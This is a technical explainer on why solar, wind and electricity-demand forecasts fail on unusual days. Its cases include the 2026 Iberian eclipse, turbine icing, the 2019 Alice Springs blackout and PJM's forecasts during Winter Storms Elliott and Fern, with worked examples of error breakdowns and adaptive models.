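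In Spain, the eclipse of 12 August 2026 came when solar output was already falling towards sunset. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, expected to lose about 5 GW, or 13% of peak demand on a typical August Wednesday. It planned to hold more reserve than usual and monitor the event continuously, according to ECO's *Eclipse solar deve reduzir produção fotovoltaica na Península Ibérica* (2026). SOL (2026) reported that control centres' forecasting models already accounted for how solar output behaves in an eclipse.

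El Español's *España sufrirá mayor vacío de generación fotovoltaica que el resto de Europa* (2026) reports that operators across Europe expected to lose up to 9.7 GW of solar generation in total. They also froze planned grid outages during the eclipse and used updated solar forecasts in real-time decisions. Spain's task was easier than California's in one respect, because the eclipse came in the evening and mostly brought forward a decline in solar power that operators handle every day. California's operators had to absorb a surge of solar power before noon.

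The Spanish forecast can't yet be scored in the same way as California's. BGR's *Here's How Much Solar Power Europe Lost During The Eclipse* was published after the eclipse, but it repeats the advance estimate of 5 GW. Scoring the forecast would require Red Eléctrica's measured output, an estimate of what the panels would have produced without the eclipse, and the forecasts issued that morning.

### When smoke, dust, snow or fog blocks the sun

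The wildfires of 2020 put smoke over California's solar farms for days at a time. Many weather models represent airborne particles with a long-term average, so they can forecast a cloudless sky correctly and still predict far too much sunlight. Saharan dust causes the same problem in Europe. It can also settle on panels and keep reducing their output after the air clears.

A solar farm's own sunlight sensors can help separate these causes.

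| Cause | Measured sunlight | Output for that amount of sunlight | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke or dust in the air | Below forecast | Normal | Weather input |
| Dust on the panels | As forecast | Low | Power conversion |
| Snow on the panels | As forecast | Very low or zero | Power conversion |
| Fog that clears late | Below forecast | Normal | Weather input |

If the forecast for a solar farm assumed sunlight of 900 watts per square metre and the farm's sensor reads 600, the weather input was wrong. If the sensor reads 900 and output is still a third too low, either the conversion to megawatts is wrong or some of the panels are out of service. This test fails if snow or dust has covered the sensor as well as the panels. Rooftop panels have no such sensors, so an operator has to infer the cause from nearby solar farms and weather stations.

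A simple fix for smoke is to multiply today's forecast by yesterday's ratio of actual to forecast output. Suppose the uncorrected forecast is 10,000 MW on three successive days, and actual output is 7,500, 7,800 and 9,800 MW. On the second day, the corrected forecast is 7,500 MW, which cuts the error from 2,200 MW to 300 MW. On the third day, the smoke clears and the corrected forecast of 7,800 MW is 2,000 MW too low, while the original is only 200 MW too high. A smoke forecast is a better input because it can show when the wind will carry the smoke away. The ratio works better for dust on panels, which changes slowly until rain or cleaning removes it.

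The drop in California's solar output during the fires doesn't measure forecast error, because a forecast that accounted for smoke would have fallen too. Measuring how much a fix helps requires comparing forecasts made with and without it for the same smoky days.

Snow can also cause errors in a satellite nowcast. In visible-light images, snow on the ground looks much like low cloud, so the model may forecast little sunlight on a bright morning. If snow also covers the panels, the resulting power forecast could be right by accident until the snow slides off. Infrared images help distinguish snow from cloud.

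Fog is difficult to forecast with methods such as Open Climate Fix's OptiFlow, which move clouds across a satellite image. Fog often evaporates in place instead of moving away, so such a method can place it correctly at 9am and still miss its disappearance at 10am. A weather model can represent the evaporation but often gets the time wrong. Showing an early and a late clearing time would give the engineer more information than showing the average of the two.

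### When the wind forecast is right and the power forecast is wrong

The 100 MW wind farm in the earlier example produces 57.9 MW when the wind is 10 m/s. If ice has stopped half the turbines, the farm produces about 29 MW in the same wind. The power forecast is then too high even if the weather model predicts the wind speed correctly, because the conversion to power assumes that all the turbines can run. Lighter ice is harder to account for because the turbines keep turning but produce less power at each wind speed, since the ice changes the shape of the blades.

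In February 2021, ice stopped many wind turbines in Texas during a severe freeze. Gas plants and other power stations also failed, and the shortage forced ERCOT to cut power to millions of people. The wind capacity lost to ice does not measure forecast error, because some forecasts could have accounted for the loss. A day-ahead forecast issued before a farm's turbines froze was too high unless it had predicted the ice, but a forecast issued an hour after the farm reported them frozen could have been accurate.

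Separating weather error from conversion error requires three forecasts for the same hour. Suppose the original forecast is 6,000 MW, a rerun with the measured wind gives 5,500 MW, and a second rerun that also uses the actual number of available turbines gives 3,200 MW. If actual output is 3,000 MW, the wind forecast accounts for 500 MW of the error and the missing turbines for 2,300 MW. The remaining 200 MW comes from the conversion model or from ice on turbines that were still running. This breakdown can't be calculated from a published total of frozen capacity.

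Live counts of running turbines can correct the forecast for the next few hours, but a day-ahead forecast has to predict ice. Hydro-Québec's tests of GFT-HQ showed that a learned weather model can give some warning. The conversion model then has to turn the risk of ice into a range of possible output. If a farm has a 30% chance of losing 50 MW, the forecast should not just lower its output by 15 MW, because an engineer would then prepare for a 15 MW loss when the actual loss would be either zero or 50 MW.

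Very strong wind causes a similar error. Many turbines shut down at about 25 m/s to prevent damage, so if the forecast is 24 m/s and the actual wind is 26 m/s, a 100 MW farm that was expected to run at full output can produce nothing. All three weather models in the Norwegian test underestimated strong winds. This bias causes no power error while the turbines stay at full output, but when the actual wind is above the shutdown speed and the forecast is below it, the forecast misses the loss of the whole farm's output.

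Turbines also restart only after the wind drops well below the shutdown speed. Suppose they stop at 25 m/s and restart at 22 m/s. At 23 m/s, the farm may be at full output because the storm is still building, or at zero because it has just passed. A conversion model given only the current wind speed will predict something in between. To predict the correct output, it also needs the recent wind or the turbines' current state.

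Cleaning the training data can make forecasts of icing and storm shutdowns worse. Developers often delete hours with strong wind and no output because they look like meter faults, but some of those hours are the archive's only examples of icing or storm shutdown. Developers should check the turbines' status records before deleting such hours, and should keep and label the genuine shutdowns.

### The Alice Springs blackout

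On Sunday 13 October 2019, a cloud passed over Alice Springs, in Australia's Northern Territory, and at 2:18pm the town's whole power system failed. About 12,000 customers lost power, some for half an hour and others for up to ten hours. Early news reports focused on the cloud. The Utilities Commission, the territory's regulator, investigated with the engineering consultancy Entura. The Australian Energy Council's *Is there a cloud over NT's energy transition?* summarises their findings.

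The Uterne solar farm produced a fairly steady 3.3 MW until 1:43pm. Its output then swung between about 3.6 MW and 0.5 MW as the cloud passed. The largest possible drop was about 3 MW, less than the 4.1 MW rating of one of the newer gas engines at the town's main power station. Rooftop panels also lost output, but the summary doesn't include a figure. If output from the 14.5 MW of installed rooftop panels had fallen from 60% to 30% of capacity, the loss would have been another 4.4 MW.

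The inquiry described the loss of solar output as "unforeseen" by the people managing the system. There is no forecast in megawatts to compare with the actual output, so the error can't be traced to either the weather input or the conversion to power. The control room had no usable warning, and a bad prediction by a machine-learning model is not known to have contributed.

Most of the failures came after the drop in solar output. The system had too little spinning reserve, and its regulating reserve, the part that responds automatically to small changes, was zero at best. About four hours earlier, a large generator had dropped out of automatic control, and no one in either control room had noticed. The generator's spare capacity still looked like reserve, but the automatic system could no longer use it.

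Several gas engines were running close to their limits when they had to make up for the lost solar power. When one tripped, the town's battery supplied about 2 MW. Its output rose to about 6 MW after a second engine tripped and to 8 MW after a third. This overloaded the battery, and its own protection disconnected it.

Automatic load shedding should have cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. Entura found that the battery and engines had kept frequency from falling far enough to trigger it. NT Utilities Commission's *August 2024 Progress Report* (2024) adds that a mechanical relay had failed, which disabled one stage of the load-shedding scheme.

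Entura concluded that the cloud started the sequence but was not a root cause, because a power system has to withstand ordinary cloud. The blackout would not have happened if automatic control, the gas engines, the battery and load shedding had all worked as expected. If only two of the four had worked, at least some parts of the system would probably have stayed energised.

A solar nowcast might still have helped. Uterne's output became unstable 35 minutes before the blackout, and a warning at that point could have prompted staff to start another engine. But staff didn't know that one of their generators had stopped responding to automatic signals. With an accurate forecast, they would have known how much reserve they needed, but not that some of the reserve they had wouldn't work.

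The inquiry gave the two government-owned power companies 33 actions, two of which dealt with solar forecasting. One company, Power and Water, built a self-learning forecast of rooftop solar and used it in a demand forecast that updates every five minutes. It went live in July 2021, and the company that runs the power stations adopted it in its control rooms. NT Utilities Commission (2022) called it a significant improvement in the data available to operators but gave no error figures.

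Staff also received alarms for generators that leave automatic control, and separate displays for spinning and regulating reserve. The companies capped the battery's output and repaired the failed relay. By August 2024 the commission counted all 33 actions as complete, although Power and Water was still adjusting some load-shedding settings. The company said the finished work had already proved effective in similar events.

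### Official inquiries since 2025

The official inquiries into the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 explained it as a failure to control voltage. Voltage rose too high, power plants disconnected, and each disconnection made the next more likely. The inquiries did not identify an error in a solar or wind forecast as the cause, although high solar output on that sunny day had led to early speculation about renewables.

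AEMO's account of the 34 false zero forecasts on 19 August 2025 describes a forecasting failure that better weather data would not have prevented. The published figures for California's large manual demand changes on 14 and 15 March 2025 don't separate the effect of any solar forecast error from that of generators departing from their schedules.

### Warning signs an engineer can check

The easiest warning to automate is one for an input outside the training range. If a model's training data for a site includes no wind speeds above 24 m/s, a forecast wind speed of 27 m/s should trigger a warning. Combinations of inputs need checking too. Freezing temperatures, damp air and moderate wind may each be common in the training data, while the combination that puts ice on turbine blades is rare. The software can count how many past days had a similar set of inputs to today's and warn staff when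 it finds only a few.

This check can't detect a condition that the inputs leave out. On the morning of an eclipse, for example, the temperature, cloud and height of the sun may all look normal. The forecasting team therefore needs a calendar of eclipses and has to read smoke, dust, snow and icing bulletins every day.

Repeated nowcast errors in the same direction are another warning sign. Suppose a nowcast's usual error is 200 MW, and solar output has been 150 MW below it in each of the last six five-minute periods. Each error is normal in size, but six in a row in the same direction would happen only about 3% of the time if errors were independent. In practice, consecutive errors tend to have the same sign, so the operator should use past runs of errors to decide how long a run should trigger an alarm. The alarm should compare the nowcast with what the solar farms could have produced without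 curtailment, or curtailment will look like a forecast failure.

A map of forecast errors can narrow down the cause. Errors that spread from west to east suggest a weather front arriving early. If output drops at every site with the same supplier or type of turbine, a data or equipment fault is more likely. When sunlight readings match the forecast but output doesn't, staff should check for snow, dust and unreported outages.

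A stale satellite feed may give no visible sign, because the nowcast can keep issuing new numbers from an old image. A cloud moving at 15 m/s travels 54 km in an hour, so an hour-old image could put the edge of a cloud bank on the wrong side of a city. The screen should show when the satellite took the image, because the file's arrival time and the forecast's issue time can be recent even when the image is old. Software can also raise an alarm if successive daylight images are identical.

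The remedy for a stale satellite feed is to switch to a forecast that doesn't use satellite images until the feed recovers. The other warning signs often don't show whether the forecast will be too high or too low, so operators need more reserve instead. At Alice Springs, they would also have needed to check that each generator counted as reserve could still respond.

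## Demand forecasts on unusual days

A demand forecast can fail even when the weather forecast is right, because people change what they do. Snow closes schools, families stay at home for a holiday, and battery owners respond to prices. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern American states and Washington, D.C., underestimated demand by 9,000 MW in one winter storm and overestimated it by almost 11,000 MW in another.

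### Beyond the coldest day in the data

*Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Anastasio, 2020) describes PJM's demand forecasting system. Its inputs are the season, day and hour, holidays, the weather, recent demand, and a forecast of rooftop solar output. Several neural networks predict demand for each hour of the next seven days, and one uses "effective temperature", which accounts for wind in winter. Other models use similar past days, and PJM blends the results. The models run every hour, and staff then edit the figures for today and tomorrow. PJM uses the result to decide which plants to start and to dispatch them, so the forecast is a default input that staff can override.

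Demand is hard to forecast on very cold days because the training data may contain no similar days. Suppose the coldest day in the data was 10°F (−12°C), when demand reached 130,000 MW, and demand had been rising by 1,000 MW for each degree the temperature fell. If tomorrow will be 0°F, a linear model continues the trend and predicts 140,000 MW. Boosted trees predict about 130,000 MW, because a tree can split the data only between temperatures that occur in it. Every tree gives the same output for 0°F as for 10°F, so adding more trees doesn't help. A neural network may continue the trend or level off, depending on the mathematical functions it uses.

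Extending a straight line to colder temperatures can also give the wrong demand. Heat pumps lose efficiency in severe cold and may switch on electric backup heaters, which makes demand rise faster. Once heaters are running all the time, demand rises more slowly. PJM's long-term planning model joins several straight lines to handle these changes, and PJM's *Load Forecast Supplement* explains that the 2024 version added another breakpoint for very cold weather. Estimating the new segment's slope still requires data from some very cold days.

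A developer can also fit a linear model first and train boosted trees on its errors. When the temperature falls below the coldest day in the training data, the linear model's forecast keeps rising while the trees' correction stays fixed. Using recent demand as an input also helps, but only after a delay, so it is of little use when the temperature drops 40 degrees in a day.

### Winter Storm Elliott

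An Arctic front crossed the eastern United States on 23 December 2022, the Friday before Christmas. The table gives PJM's forecasts of each day's peak demand, from its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023). The actual figures add back the demand that customers cut at PJM's request.

| Day | Earlier forecast (MW) | Final forecast (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Final error |
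|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December | 124,600 | 126,968 | 136,010 | 6.6% too low |
| 24 December | 124,000 | 121,723 | 131,113 | 7.2% too low |

Staff raised the forecast for 23 December by about 2,400 MW, which removed a fifth of the error, but their judgement made the next day's forecast worse. Early on 23 December, demand was below the forecast. The forecasting team concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would do so again on Christmas Eve. The final forecast for 24 December was about 2,300 MW lower than the earlier one, although some of that reduction may have come from newer weather data.

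The team had a good reason to think this way, because PJM had usually forecast too much demand over Christmas and staff had spent recent years learning to correct for it. But those holidays were milder. Closing an office saves less electricity when its workers are heating their homes in bitter cold, which is probably why the usual correction failed. Even the lowest demand on 24 December was higher than the peak on that date in any of the previous ten years.

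PJM had trained its models on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which included no cold as severe as Elliott's. A record starting several months earlier would have included 31 January 2019, when the average effective temperature across PJM fell to −5°F, compared with −7°F during Elliott. However, that day was neither a holiday nor a weekend, and older data also reflect older habits and fewer solar panels. PJM checked whether enough households had switched to electric heating to explain the error and found no sign of it.

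Other operators made similar mistakes. MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact to Electric and Natural Gas* summarises a joint inquiry by FERC and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. The inquiry found that most demand forecasts were too low, and that the average error on 23 and 24 December was just under 10%. It blamed inaccurate weather forecasts, changes in customers' behaviour, and the lack of past data for extreme cold on a holiday weekend. Duke Energy Carolinas' forecast was about 10% too low, according to ScottMadden's *Winter Storm Elliott*.

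### How much the forecast error mattered

At PJM, generator failures mattered far more than the demand forecast error. The grid operator began 23 December with about 158,000 MW of capacity it expected to be available. Even if it had forecast demand perfectly, it would have expected 22,000 MW to spare. By the next morning's peak, about 47,000 MW was unavailable, five times the forecast error. Owners reported 92% of the failures either less than an hour ahead or after they had happened.

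A better forecast could have helped a little. On the evening of 23 December, it was too late to call on about 3,000 MW of slow-starting plant. Another 1,692 MW was out for maintenance, and PJM could recall it only with 72 hours' notice. But an operator that expected 22,000 MW to spare might not have called on either.

PJM did not have to cut off customers involuntarily, but several of its southern neighbours did. FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) puts the total cut at more than 5,400 MW, the largest controlled cut recorded on the eastern grid. At the worst moment, unplanned failures had put 90,500 MW of generation out of service. A 10% forecast error makes such a shortage worse, and operators don't see the problem until it is too late to bring slow-starting plants online.

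### January 2026: the opposite error

Winter Storm Fern brought heavy snow and ice to PJM's area from 23 to 26 January 2026, followed by days of severe cold. On 22 January PJM forecast a record peak of 147,300 MW for Tuesday 27 January. The actual peak was 136,400 MW.

The table shows the forecasts for four days. The earlier forecasts for 28 to 30 January date from 27 January and come from PA Environment Daily's *PJM Continues Cold Weather Operations, Projects Breaking Winter Peak Demand Record* (2026). The other figures, some of them preliminary, are from PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026).

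| Day | Earlier forecast (MW) | Forecast at 6pm the day before (MW) | Demand bid in the day-ahead market (MW) | Actual peak (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 147,300 | 147,200 | 137,200 | 136,400 |
| 28 January | 144,400 | 144,400 | 133,200 | 136,600 |
| 29 January | 145,300 | 141,400 | 135,900 | 139,000 |
| 30 January | 148,000 | 141,700 | 132,600 | 138,500 |

PJM's explanation of its record forecast suggests that warmer weather than expected accounts for roughly 6,000 MW of the 10,900 MW error. PJM started from the existing record of about 144,000 MW, set on 22 January 2025, then added 2,000 MW for a year's growth and 2,000 MW because it expected temperatures 2°F lower. That implies about 1,000 MW per degree, and the effective temperature turned out 6°F warmer than forecast. The remaining error of about 5,000 MW includes the effect of closed schools and offices along with all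 other causes. PJM hasn't published an estimate of how much was due to closures.

Closures are hard to include in demand forecasts because schools announce them late. PJM publishes its day-ahead forecast by 1pm, but schools announce closures between 10pm and 5am, shortly before demand peaks between 7am and 9am. The announcements also come from many places in different formats. PJM notes that remote work has made closures more common, so a model trained on older snow days may underestimate their effect.

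The electricity buyers' bids were much closer to actual demand than PJM's forecast on the first two days, but PJM did better on the other two. Bids aren't pure forecasts, because buyers can leave some purchases until the real-time market. Over the whole event, they bid an average of 5.9% less than PJM forecast. Still, a gap of 10,000 MW was a good reason to ask what the buyers knew.

The monthly average does not show how large the error can be on an unusual day. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) puts PJM's average forecast error for January at 1.73% for all hours and 1.87% for peak hours. The error at the peak on 27 January was 7.9%.

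PJM (2026) also linked lower demand in mid-December 2025 to milder temperatures than forecast, but two cold spells in one winter are weak evidence for a permanent correction for weather forecasts that are too cold. Applying such a correction before another storm like Elliott would make a dangerous underestimate of demand larger.

### What had changed since Elliott

PJM prepared more cautiously for Fern in 2026 than for Elliott, for which it had committed no slow-starting plants in advance. Monitoring Analytics (2026), PJM's independent market monitor, reports that PJM scheduled plants early for Fern, as it had for winter events in 2024 and 2025.

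Because the fuel market required gas plants to arrange fuel for the whole weekend, PJM had to commit them by 9am on Friday for a period ending at 10am on Tuesday. It therefore relied on a forecast of Tuesday's peak made four days ahead. Based on the same forecast, PJM also held back about 5,000 MW of oil-fired turbines on Sunday and Monday, except for emergencies, to save fuel for the days it expected to be worse.

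Power plants also performed much better. PJM puts outages during the event at 24,300 MW, or 13% of capacity, compared with 24% during Elliott. Gas production in the Northeast fell by about 5%, compared with 30% in 2022. PJM had enough power to sell emergency supplies to its neighbours.

From 24 January to 1 February, PJM paid $797.6 million in uplift, which goes to plants whose market income doesn't cover their costs. About 99% went to plants that mainly burn gas. Running plants for demand that never appeared would have added to the bill, but extremely high gas prices also raised it, as did PJM's decision to keep some plants running for fear that they wouldn't restart in the cold.

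### Lockdowns and adaptive models

The lockdowns of spring 2020 changed electricity demand for months. Demand fell by roughly a tenth in parts of the United States and by 15% or more in Italy and France. A model that used only weather and calendar data would have overestimated demand by about as much on the first days, because it would still have predicted an ordinary working week.

An adaptive model uses its recent errors to adjust its forecasts. The simplest version moves its forecast each day by a fixed share of the latest error. The table shows what happens when demand drops by 10,000 MW, permanently or for one day, with a share of 50% or 10%. A positive error means the forecast was too high.

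| Day | Lasting drop, 50% | Lasting drop, 10% | One-day drop, 50% | One-day drop, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10,000 | +10,000 | +10,000 | +10,000 |
| 2 | +5,000 | +9,000 | −5,000 | −1,000 |
| 3 | +2,500 | +8,100 | −2,500 | −900 |
| 5 | +625 | +6,561 | −625 | −729 |

The fast model adjusts to a lockdown within a week, while the slow model is still badly wrong. But after a single unusual day, the fast model's forecast for the next morning is 5,000 MW too low, when the danger is a shortage. Neither model suits both cases, and on the first day nobody can tell from the error alone whether the change will last. PJM's forecasters faced the same difficulty in 2022, when they saw low demand one morning and lowered the next day's forecast to match.

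Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude tested adaptive methods for forecasting French electricity demand during the 2020 lockdown. They used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, such as temperature or time of day. A Kalman filter adjusted the weight on each curve after every new observation, so the effect of working days could shrink while the effect of temperature stayed much the same. They also used data from Italy, which had locked down about a week earlier, to anticipate the change in France. The adaptive models had much lower errors than the fixed ones, and combining several of them reduced errors further.

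De Vilmarest and Goude later won a competition on the data platform IEEE DataPort to forecast demand after the first lockdowns. Entrants made day-ahead forecasts for about a month in early 2021. They again used Kalman filters to adapt standard statistical and machine-learning models, then combined the results. They argued that adapting a model keeps what it has learned about the weather, which a simple extrapolation of recent demand would lose. This is good evidence for adaptive methods in an unsettled period, but it covers one place and one month. The pandemic was almost a year old by then, so the competition didn't test the first days of a sudden change.

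### Demand that doesn't follow the weather

Some changes in demand come from equipment that the operator can't see. For example, snow on rooftop solar panels raises metered demand. A demand model that receives a solar forecast can allow for this only if that forecast accounts for the snow.

Home batteries are harder to predict because they can switch between charging and discharging. If 100,000 batteries are each charging at 5 kW and a price change makes them all discharge at that rate, demand falls by 1,000 MW within minutes. A model trained under the old tariff would predict charging and discharging at the wrong hours. The operator needs to know the tariff and the number of batteries, since neither can be worked out from temperature.

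Paying customers to cut demand doesn't guarantee a predictable response. During Winter Storm Elliott, companies that manage these cuts told PJM to expect a reduction of 4,336 MW on 23 December, but PJM estimates it got about 1,100 MW. The next morning it expected about 7,400 MW and got 2,400 MW. PJM notes that a customer's demand may already be low for other reasons, such as a public appeal to save power. A factory closed for Christmas, for example, has little demand left to cut. An operator should therefore forecast the response from what customers are using that day rather than from the amount in their contracts.

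Data centres add a large, fairly constant demand that, apart from cooling, depends more on computing than on the weather. A model that corrects its forecasts by a percentage can therefore overcorrect at peak demand. If 2,000 MW of new data centres have opened since training, the model's forecast is about 2.9% too low at night, when other demand is 70,000 MW. Adding 2.9% to a peak forecast of 140,000 MW would add 4,000 MW, twice the true amount. Adding a fixed 2,000 MW would be right at both times. Metering large data centres separately would be better still, because the operator could then remove their demand from the data used to learn the effect of temperature.

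Data-centre loads can also disappear suddenly. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in northern Virginia, part of PJM's area, dropped off the grid after a fault on a power line, according to a NERC review published in January 2025. The centres' own protection had switched them to backup power. A weather-based forecast can't predict such an event, so the operator has to prepare for it as it would for the loss of a large power station, except that the result is a surplus of power instead of a shortage.

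The number of planned data centres is a poor guide to tomorrow's demand. Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* reports that PJM has lowered its long-term forecast, which it uses to plan power lines and buy future capacity. The control room's forecast needs data on which sites are running now and whether their owners plan to change their electricity use in the next few days.

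### Preparing for a day without a precedent

PJM's software can suggest similar past days for staff to choose from. These suggestions are useful if staff also list how the past days differ from the day being forecast. For 27 January 2026, the record day a year earlier was a sensible starting point. PJM adjusted it for growth and temperature, but the published calculation did not adjust for closures after a snowstorm. Winter Storm Elliott had hardly any precedent, because Christmas Eve had not fallen on a Saturday since 2016 and the cold was outside the training data.

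When the best match is poor, a few scenarios are more informative than one number. Based on the rough figures above, PJM would have had these options for 27 January.

| Temperature | Schools and offices open | Widespread closures |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 147,000 MW | 142,000 MW |
| 6°F warmer | 141,000 MW | 136,000 MW |

The 5,000 MW effect of closures was known only in hindsight, so an operator would have had to estimate it from other snow days. Even a crude estimate would have shown that the forecast was at the top of the range. Staff could also have updated the forecast at 5am, once they knew about the closures. That would have been too late to change the weekend's gas purchases but in time to stand down plants that can start and stop quickly.

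How much plant an operator should commit depends on the cost of being wrong. If customers lose $10,000 for every megawatt-hour they don't receive, cutting off 5,000 MW for four hours costs them $200 million, about the same as PJM's uplift of $203 million on 27 January alone. Preparing for the top of the range is easy to justify when a shortage is likely or could last for days, as in Texas in 2021, but it is an expensive way to guard against a small risk. Where possible, an operator should first commit the slow plants that it can't call on later and leave the flexible ones until the forecast improves.

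The control room also has to return to the normal model after an unusual period. PJM reruns its forecasts daily with the actual weather, as ERCOT does, which helps show whether behaviour is still unusual. An operator can keep the normal model running in the background and switch back once it has been more accurate than the adjusted forecast for several days. Any manual correction for school closures should expire when the schools reopen.

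Unusual days should stay in the archive with labels, as storm shutdowns at wind farms should. For PJM, 23 and 24 December 2022 are among the few examples of extreme cold at Christmas. If a model has inputs for closures, holidays and the cuts in use requested of customers, it can learn the effect of the cold from those days without treating everything else that happened on them as normal.
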